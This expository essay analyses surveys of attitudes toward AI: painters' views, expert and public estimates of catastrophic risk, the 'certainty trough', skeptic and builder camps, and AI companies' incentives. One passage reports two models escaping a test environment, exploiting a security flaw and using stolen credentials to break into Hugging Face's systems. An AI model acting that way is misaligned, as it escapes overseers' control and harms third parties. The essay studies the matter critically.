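Digital painters are a good test of how people react when AI imitates their own work. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese painters, 11 of them professionals, every year from 2021 to 2025. The painters rated their agreement with each survey statement from 0 to 10.

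| Average agreement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using generative AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

The painters' opinion of AI started low and fell further before rising steeply and leveling off, without an early peak of enthusiasm. In 2021 one painter called AI a toy. A year later, when AI images were all over social media, another who had been curious at first called them "shallow, soulless." The painters said they understood AI better by then, but this had not made them like it.

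Four painters dropped out during the study, but this can't explain the later rise. Fifteen people took part in 2022. Even if the two who left after that had both given AI a score of 0, the remaining 13 would have averaged only 1.4 that year, far below the 8.07 of 2024. (The paper's head counts may be slightly off, since 13 people giving whole-number scores can't average 7.57, though 14 can.)

Average agreement that AI can reproduce some aspects of artistic style rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024, while worry that AI would make artworks more alike fell from 7.40 to 2.57. Image generators were improving rapidly during this period, which probably accounts for much of the change. A painter who dismissed AI images in 2022 may have been right about the images available then.

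But the painters' circumstances changed too. Meng and colleagues found that peer pressure often led to "reluctant adoption," in which painters took up AI because others had. By 2025, professionals rated AI almost 8 on average and hobbyists about 6, and the professionals were less worried that AI would reduce demand for artists' work. This is surprising, since professionals have more to lose. Perhaps a professional with a deadline gains more from a faster tool than someone who paints for pleasure. It may also be hard to keep disapproving of something one has to use every day. The comparison includes only five professionals and three hobbyists, so even the difference is uncertain.

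As the painters came to accept AI as a tool for their own work, they grew more concerned about who owns the copyright in what it makes. By 2024 their concern was close to the top of the scale, and it stayed there.

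## Beliefs about AI's dangers among builders, experts and outsiders

People who work on AI disagree about its dangers at least as much as about its usefulness. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at opposite extremes. Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and permanent. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on the methods behind today's AI systems, puts the chance below 1%.

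People closer to AI development could differ from others in how much they fear AI, in how sure they are of their view, or in both. Suppose two engineers both think AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks 0.5% or 30% would be almost as reasonable, while the other would need a lot of new evidence to change his mind. Most surveys would record 5% for both without measuring how sure each of them is.

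### The certainty trough

The best-known theory of how closeness affects certainty comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. American planners wanted to know whether their missiles could destroy Soviet missiles in underground silos, which required landing very close to them. Nobody could test this under wartime conditions. The US fired its test missiles across the Pacific, not over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union, so analysts had to estimate their accuracy on a route the missiles had never flown.

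The people who produced the missile accuracy estimates knew the weak points in their work and had some doubts. Certainty was highest among people who were committed to the missiles but had no part in producing the estimates, such as managers and officers who relied on them. People who distrusted the missile program or backed a rival technology had the greatest doubts. For example, Barry Goldwater, a 1964 presidential candidate, wanted more bombers and made doubts about missile accuracy part of his campaign.

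In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes uncertainty about a technology as fairly high among the people who produce knowledge about it, lowest among its committed users (the certainty trough), and highest among hostile outsiders. MacKenzie argues that it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and people who know nothing about it to be afraid.

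Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, calls a similar effect "distance lends enchantment." Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, give two reasons why scientists outside a specialty become certain about its findings before the specialists do. The outsiders learn about the research from journals, colleagues and the news, which leave out most of the arguments. People who use research also tend to face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, and small doubts are hard to maintain once they have decided.

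Distance can make people more certain that something is bad, as well as that it is good. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins says that scientific work looks more decisively perfect, or more decisively wrong, from further away. Goldwater, who doubted that the missiles were accurate, is a possible example, since he may have been quite certain that they were inaccurate.

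### Objections to the trough

*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post from an academic reading group, objects that the graph mixes closeness to the technology with politics. Goldwater's doubts probably came more from his support for bombers than from his distance from the laboratory. People with very different aims could also use the same doubts. A course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie as saying that they were used to argue for bombers, larger warheads and a more dovish defense policy.

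A more serious objection is that people who produce knowledge may be overconfident about it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied scientists who build and use climate models. She found it hard to separate producers from users, partly because people in many places contribute to the models. For instance, a scientist who writes the code for clouds may rely on someone else's code for the oceans. She also found that modelers were sometimes worse than some users at noticing their models' flaws.

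*Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelers, quotes Lahsen's report that meteorologists accused the modelers of having a "fortress mentality." These meteorologists wanted a chance to check the models themselves, so they had a grievance. Still, people may plausibly become attached to something they have spent years building, and the certainty trough doesn't account for this.

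Builders can also sound more certain than they are. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplant of animal organs and tissues into humans. Scientists close to the research were often unsure about its future but made strong claims for it when acting as entrepreneurs. Brown and Michael also found that the certainty trough narrowed over time, as disappointing results left fewer people certain.

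Many AI researchers are in a similar position, because they work for companies that need investors. Public statements about safety by the head of an AI company are therefore weak evidence of how sure she is in private.

### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey on this question in 2023, polling 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%.

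AI Impacts asked another random group of these researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. This is inconsistent with the first group's lower answer, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Many researchers probably had no settled number in mind, although the survey didn't measure their uncertainty directly. The answers are also three years old, and AI systems can do far more now.

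Field's survey is newer and much smaller, but it compares people in different roles. He surveyed 111 AI experts, a group he defined as anyone who had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or had worked in it for at least a year. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey. About 10% of the people he emailed responded.

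Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
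| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks are overstated, but the difference could easily be chance. The averages imply that only 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers answered these questions. Safety researchers were far more worried than either other group, and this gap is too large to be chance. But people who are already worried about AI have a reason to go into safety research, so this selection could explain the whole gap.

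Field concludes that experts hold one of two broad views of AI. Those who see it as a "controllable tool" tend to think that people can turn it off, that it won't have its own goals and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

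These beliefs tend to go together, but many experts don't fit neatly into either view. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

### Whether experts who know the arguments worry more

Many of the experts knew little about the ideas behind these worries. One such idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The table shows how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety research. The middle column is 100% minus the other two.

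| Concept | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values) | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

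Only 21% of experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract misreports as the share who had *heard of* it. Many experts were also unfamiliar with some specialized terms from ordinary machine learning. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. So a large part of the gap in knowledge may reflect how specialized AI research is.

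Field suggests that some experts are skeptical of AI's risks because they don't know the research on them. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But safety researchers could account for much of this difference. About 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the 15% is probably 3 people out of 20. The 7 safety researchers' average response was 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all 7 knew the term, 3 of the other 13 people who knew it agreed, or 23%. With so few people, the difference between 23% and 41% could be due to chance.

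Field also tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning survey participants to read one of four short passages, three of which warned about AI or other advanced technologies. Their views barely changed. This is weak evidence against his explanation, because a short passage can't teach much and each group had only about 20 people. A talk and discussion at Harvard seemed to change people's estimates more, but mostly among those who had heard little about the subject before.

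### Experts on AI risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Many of the panelists work on AI safety, policy or governance, so they are closer to studying AI's risks than to building AI. People who think the risks are imaginary are less likely to work on them or to take part in three rounds of rating them.

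The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 16.6% for harm from competition between AI developers or countries. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks, it was still above 10% for five of them and above 5% for all 24.

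These estimates are higher than the median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey and cover only five years, but Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Someone could expect a loss of that size from AI-assisted cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

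The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how precisely the researchers estimated the panel's average. It doesn't measure how unsure the individual experts were, because a panel whose members were each certain of a different answer could produce the same interval.

### The public's concern and the experts' probabilities

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked US adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Seventy-three percent were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised these figures.

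The 73% is a share of people, while the researchers' 5% is the chance that the median researcher gave to a particular outcome, so comparing the two can't show whether the public is far more afraid than people in the field. The public might think this outcome more or less likely than researchers do.

A person's level of concern about AI depends on more than how likely they think a disaster is. Two people could both think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity. One might be very concerned, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The other might be less concerned, because she thinks the outcome is unlikely and she can't do anything about it. Similarly, two people who are both "somewhat concerned" might put the chance at 0.5% and 40%.

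Quinnipiac also asked only how concerned people were that AI *could potentially* threaten human survival, and someone can be concerned about a possibility without estimating its probability. Only about 2% of respondents didn't choose a level of concern, while 12% gave no opinion on whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. People who know little about AI can still say how they feel about it, so their answers don't show how sure they are.

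Experts can look much like the public when asked about concern instead of probability. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That question is not closely comparable to Quinnipiac's, because people can think researchers should worry about something without worrying about it themselves.

Much of the public's fear is about people misusing AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. One expert in Field's survey similarly wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. The Delphi study's panel rated cyberattacks, weapons, competition between developers and the concentration of power among the most severe risks.

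The public and some builders seem to differ on how fast AI should develop. Quinnipiac found that 47% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In Field's survey, about 36% of people in industry favored rapid development, while most safety researchers wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon." That 36% is only about five people, too few to infer much about the industry. Their support for rapid development also doesn't show that they think AI is safe, since builders can have other reasons for continuing.

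### How well the certainty trough fits AI

The certainty trough fits some beliefs about what AI can do. In METR's studies of programmers, outside experts overestimated AI's time savings by more than the programmers did, and METR's staff, who had helped produce the evidence, later reported the smallest gains. The work of MacKenzie and Collins suggests this pattern, but these findings concern the size of people's estimates rather than how sure they were.

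The certainty trough is harder to apply to beliefs about catastrophe, partly because nobody has evidence quite like that of the missile analysts, who had test flights to work from and knew the limits of those tests. Researchers can test whether an AI system will deceive a user or help with a cyberattack, but they can't test whether AI would cause human extinction. An engineer who trains AI systems may have no better evidence about extinction than a philosopher or an economist.

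Lahsen had difficulty separating producers from users, and the problem is worse in AI. A researcher may build a model, use it to write her code and own shares in the company that sells it. She could count as a producer, who would be expected to have some doubts, or as a committed user, who would be expected to have few.

The general public doesn't fit at the other end of the graph either. Goldwater and the other critics of missiles had a rival technology or policy to defend, while many people have no fixed view of AI. In Pew's 2024 survey, a third of the public did not know whether AI would help or harm them, which is different from distrusting what the experts say.

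The limited evidence on how strongly people in different roles hold their views doesn't clearly support the certainty trough. If safety researchers are the main producers of knowledge about AI's dangers, the trough predicts that they will be less certain than people who are committed to AI but don't study its dangers. But across Field's nine statements, safety researchers' average answers were 1.1 points from the midpoint of the scale, compared with 0.4 for academics and 0.5 for people in industry.

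However, a group's average may be far from the midpoint only because its members agree with one another. If half of a group strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, the average would be in the middle, even though everyone was sure. There were also only seven safety researchers, most of them from a single program, so their agreement may not be typical of other safety researchers.

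A proper test of the certainty trough would ask people in different roles for their uncertainty as well as their best estimate. For example, they could give the chance that AI will kill more than a million people by 2035, then the lowest and highest figures they consider reasonable. The survey would need separate results for people who train AI systems, people who test them for dangers, managers and investors who rely on those tests, regular users, and active opponents. If the trough exists, the managers and investors should give the narrowest ranges. Asking some participants to answer anonymously and others under their own names would show how much public statements exaggerate certainty.

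Saeri and colleagues may already have useful data. Their experts divided their probability for each risk among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who puts 90% on one level is more certain than one who spreads it over all five. The data are public, so if they include each expert's job, someone could compare certainty across roles. The first-round answers would be best for this, because the experts gave them before reading one another's reasons.

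Such a comparison would show which group is most certain, but not whether its certainty is justified. To answer Lahsen's objection, researchers would also need forecasts they could check within a year or two, such as whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion in damage. If builders gave wide ranges and still missed the outcome more often than outsiders did, their doubts would not have made them better judges of AI's dangers.

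## Skeptics, worried observers and profit-seeking builders

People often sort the AI debate into three camps. Skeptics doubt that AI is as capable or useful as its makers claim. Worried observers, who work outside the industry, think AI is powerful and expect it to do harm. Builders develop and sell AI and, on this account, mainly want to profit. The division is useful partly because it explains how a skeptic and a worried observer can both oppose an AI company while disagreeing about what its products can do.

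Other writers have drawn the lines differently. In Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe doomsayers, who fear that AI could wipe out humanity; reformers, who want to fix harms that already exist, such as racist policing systems; and warriors, who talk about national security and competition with China. None of these camps consists of people who doubt AI's abilities. Builders don't have their own camp either. Schneier and Sanders note that many doomsayers are developing AI at full speed, and they discuss the heads of OpenAI and Meta among the warriors. They think money motivates some warriors and genuine security concerns motivate others. (They side with the reformers, so they had little reason to choose kind names for the other two camps.)

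The label "skeptic" describes a person's view of AI's capabilities, "worried observer" their view of its harms, and "profit-seeking builder" what they gain from it, so the same person can fit several labels. Yann LeCun worked at Meta for more than a decade, but he argues that large language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus fits all three labels. He doubts the abilities of current AI, campaigns for stricter regulation of it, and co-founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

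### Groups that emerge from survey answers

Instead of deciding on the camps in advance, researchers can look for them in people's answers. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, did this with 5,255 respondents to Pew's August 2024 survey of the US public. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups and finds the groups that best explain which answers tend to go together. Six of their nine questions were about specific worries, such as job loss and misuse of personal information. The others covered general feeling about AI, trust in AI to make important decisions, and regulation. They settled on four groups:

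| Group | Share of adults | Usual answer on the six worries | Other typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned | 68% distrust AI with important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | Extremely concerned | 79% distrust AI with important decisions |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned | 46% distrust AI with important decisions, 35% are unsure |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Mixed, often not concerned | 44% are more excited than concerned |

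These groups don't match the three camps. The "Moderate Skeptics" have fairly mild worries, and nothing in the study shows that they think AI is overrated. But the study couldn't have found the three camps even if they exist, because the survey questions, apart from the one on trust, had little to do with how capable AI is, and none covered what respondents gained from it. A sample of the general public also contains very few builders.

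Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind, not just in how worried they are. This is doubtful, because three of the four groups differ mainly in whether their members chose "somewhat," "very" or "extremely" on the same six questions. The researchers also relied partly on judgment to settle on four groups. The model fit better with each added group, up to seven, the most they tried. They rejected a five-group version partly because its smallest group would have held only 1.5% of people.

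One result suggests a difference in kind. Moderate Skeptics rated AI's driving, relative to humans', lower than the Extreme Alarm group did, despite being much less worried about AI. The researchers think trust explains this, but it doesn't, because the Extreme Alarm group trusted AI least.

Bao and colleagues had earlier found five groups in a 2020 survey of 2,700 US adults about AI's benefits as well as its risks. The largest were negative (33%), ambivalent (29%) and tepid (24%). Neither study found a sizable group of Americans who were simply enthusiastic, but the number and nature of the groups differed, probably because the survey questions were different.

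### What skeptics claim

Some skeptics expect AI to matter a great deal. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up adoption much. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests exaggerate how useful AI is, since passing a bar exam is very different from doing a lawyer's job. They think people can control AI with fairly ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on access.

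Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, are more hostile. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. In their view, a language model strings together likely words without understanding them, and readers supply the meaning. They think companies use the hype to justify worse jobs and worse public services. They also see warnings about human extinction as part of the hype, because such warnings make the product sound immensely powerful. Bender and Hanna would therefore put many worried observers and builders on the same side.

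All four of these writers study AI for a living, and Kapoor and Hanna have both worked at large technology companies. Most of the researchers in AAAI's 2025 survey also doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence. Many skeptics have therefore looked closely at AI, though few of the best-known ones train the most advanced systems.

Some of the skeptics' claims about capability have held up poorly. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. More recently, scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 3% to over 95% in 18 months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, found a previously unknown security flaw and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI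 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Such a break-in is hard to explain if language models can only recombine text they have seen before. Whether the models *understand* what they are doing is a separate question, and we can no longer infer much about what they can do from the answer.

The same incident is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safeguards. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the models, which counts against their view. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, so ordinary security measures did eventually work.

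### Why some workers don't use the AI they have

The skeptics' claim about slow adoption has held up better. The Associated Press's *Many US workers avoid AI amid ethical, job security concerns* (2026) reports a February 2026 Gallup poll in which about half of US employees said they used AI once a year or not at all, and about three in ten said they used it at least a few times a week.

Lack of access only partly explains why some workers don't use AI. Gallup also asked workers who didn't use the AI tools available at their company why they didn't. The most common reason, given by 46%, was that they preferred to keep working the way they do now. About four in ten were ethically opposed to AI, worried about data privacy or didn't believe AI could help with their work. About a quarter had tried AI at work and not found it helpful, and two in ten didn't feel prepared to use it effectively. The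 figures total well over 100%, so many people must have given more than one reason.

Doubts about AI's usefulness fit the skeptics' camp, and ethical objections fit the worried observers'. The most common reason for not using AI, a preference for working without it, fits neither camp. A contract administrator in Maryland told the Associated Press that she uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides because "it took me time to hone up my skill." She might well keep making them herself even if she thought AI made better ones.

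A quarter had tried AI and given up, which suggests that some of the gap in attitudes between users and non-users comes from disappointed users quitting.

### How much builders stand to gain

The strongest evidence that builders want profit is how much there is to make. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, reports that the company's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

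That average may be misleading. It is unclear whether the $232 billion includes the seven cofounders' shares, which were worth about $140 billion. If it does, everyone else averaged about $17 million, and typical employees had less because at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. Even a much smaller sum would give people a strong reason to want the company to succeed.

Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They would each keep about $4 billion. But Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company described the pledges as voluntary and revocable in its filing for investors. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks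 few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

The pledge is also better evidence about money than about power. Sataua reports that the cofounders planned to hold 50.1% of shareholder votes between them, and that each could give away 98% of their shares without losing a say in how to cast those votes. (A separate trust can appoint most of the board.)

Builders' views on policy often match their interests, but not always. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI, so it benefits if more people run models. Anthropic, which makes money from models that people can't download, was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI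 signed, even though they depend on the same business model as Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave security reasons for his position, including the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Willison (2026) notes that he also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. A crackdown might make the world safer and would certainly protect Anthropic's revenue. Support for a policy that serves both aims can't show which one matters more to the supporter.

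### Builders who object to what their companies are doing

Some builders have made public objections that are hard to explain by profit. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Some skeptics think the industry talks about danger to make its products seem powerful, but Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt." Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

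Resigning is stronger evidence of a builder's motives when it costs them a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take the shares of former employees who refused to sign. His decision shows that some builders care about other things more than money, but people willing to give up that much on principle are unlikely to be typical of those who stay.

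Far more builders have signed open letters, though the number seems to depend on what the letter calls for. In October 2025, a public statement called on AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it, according to Fortune (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts the staff who signed. The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" called on the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down, but did not call on any company to slow down yet. The first day's signatures are in akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

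| Signatures from current staff | Stop pursuing superintelligence for now (2025) | Develop tools for slowing AI down (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google (only Google DeepMind in 2025) | 5 | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |
| Company leaders | None at these companies | Several, including Amodei |

The 533 people at Anthropic were equal to about a tenth of its November headcount. Coxon was one of the 533 and resigned six weeks later.

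Builders seem much more willing to support a possible future slowdown than to ask their employers to stop now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause." But comparing the two statements can't show how much of the difference comes from self-interest, because models improved a lot between them and the second came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed people in the industry.

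Competition makes motives even harder to infer, because companies with different motives can behave the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes builders who think AI may need to slow down but can't risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even though all of them would prefer to slow down together. A company that only wants money races to win customers, but one that only cares about safety may race too, because it trusts itself with powerful AI more than it trusts its rivals.

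### Why pay and stated motives don't settle the question

High pay gives builders a reason to want profit, but it doesn't show that they joined for it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, and nobody could have known then that it would be worth $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that Amodei and his cofounder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities do the most good while they were still doctoral students. People who join now know much more about what they might earn, so their reasons may differ from the founders'.

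Builders' own statements are also weak evidence of their motives. A reputation for caring about safety helps a company attract staff and customers, so even an entirely selfish company would have reason to claim it cares. The reputation may also hurt the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety could lead to a political backlash. But companies list many kinds of risks in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects to lose money.

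Money can influence even honest people's beliefs. An engineer with $10 million in company shares has a reason to find the arguments for continuing to build AI convincing, and she may not notice that this affects her judgment. Builders can therefore sincerely believe that their work is good for the world largely because of their pay. People whose careers depend on warning about AI may be biased in the other direction.

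People's motives are easier to judge from what they do when their money and their stated aims conflict. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. How much they give away after that will be better evidence of their motives than anything they say now, but it will be imperfect evidence because Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares, which makes giving more attractive.

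### Whether careful companies should build the most advanced AI

Builders who fear AI often argue that someone will build very powerful systems whether or not they take part, and that if careful companies quit, less careful ones would take the lead. They conclude that it is better for careful companies to be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models, develop safeguards that others can copy, and influence regulation.

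Critics reply that a careful company can speed up the race and that commercial pressure will make the company less careful. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

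*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes three more specific charges by the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement. The Center says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause development on its own if necessary, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is central to the disagreement. A careful company at the frontier offers some protection if it will pause when its models become too dangerous, but if it won't pause unless its rivals do, it will behave much more like them when its caution matters most. Defenders of Anthropic can answer that pausing alone would achieve little if others carried on. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called in September for a lawful and verifiable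 way for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models. But if pausing alone achieves little, a careful company at the frontier also offers less protection than its supporters hoped.

Whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The builders' argument is fairly strong if other companies would have moved just as fast, but much weaker if Anthropic's success pushed them to move faster. Its staff's sincerity doesn't affect either conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good," which could happen even at a company with good intentions.

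The signatures also show that the three camps are a poor guide to who will work together. Among the signers, Marcus is a skeptic, Nate Soares and Max Tegmark are worried observers, and Rumman Chowdhury is one of the reformers Schneier and Sanders name. Several builders signed too, including Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of Anthropic's rival xAI, Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of these builders may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers, so their motives are as open to question as Anthropic's.

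### Data workers are close to AI without sharing its rewards

Engineers at AI companies are close to the technology and gain a lot from it, so their attitudes can't show which matters more. The attitudes of data labelers and raters, who check and score AI systems' answers, help separate the two influences. These workers deal directly with AI's output, but they rarely own shares in the companies whose systems they improve, and many earn little. Schneier and Sanders mention contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay.

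Some data workers distrust the systems they help make. In November 2025, the Guardian published interviews with a dozen AI raters who had begun urging friends and family to avoid generative AI or use it cautiously. One nearly marked a racist post as harmless because she didn't recognize the slur in it. After looking the word up, she wondered how many similar mistakes she and other workers had missed. She no longer lets her teenage daughter use chatbots.

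This counts against the idea that closeness to AI is enough to make people like it. It fits the idea that builders' attitudes depend partly on their rewards, but there are other explanations. Raters spend their days looking for bad answers, so they see more of AI's failures than most people do. Rushed deadlines and poor treatment could also make them resent the companies. Some distrusted AI before they started, like the annotator who applied out of a "know-your-enemy impulse." A journalist looking for worried raters will also find some even if most raters are content.

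Researchers could compare people who do similar work for different rewards. Some AI companies employ staff to test models for errors and dangerous behavior. Like contract raters, these staff spend their days looking for failures, but they have good salaries and often shares. If they trusted AI much more than contract raters who saw the same answers, how closely they work with AI could not explain the difference, and reward would be a leading candidate. Researchers would still need to ask both groups what they thought of AI before they took the job.
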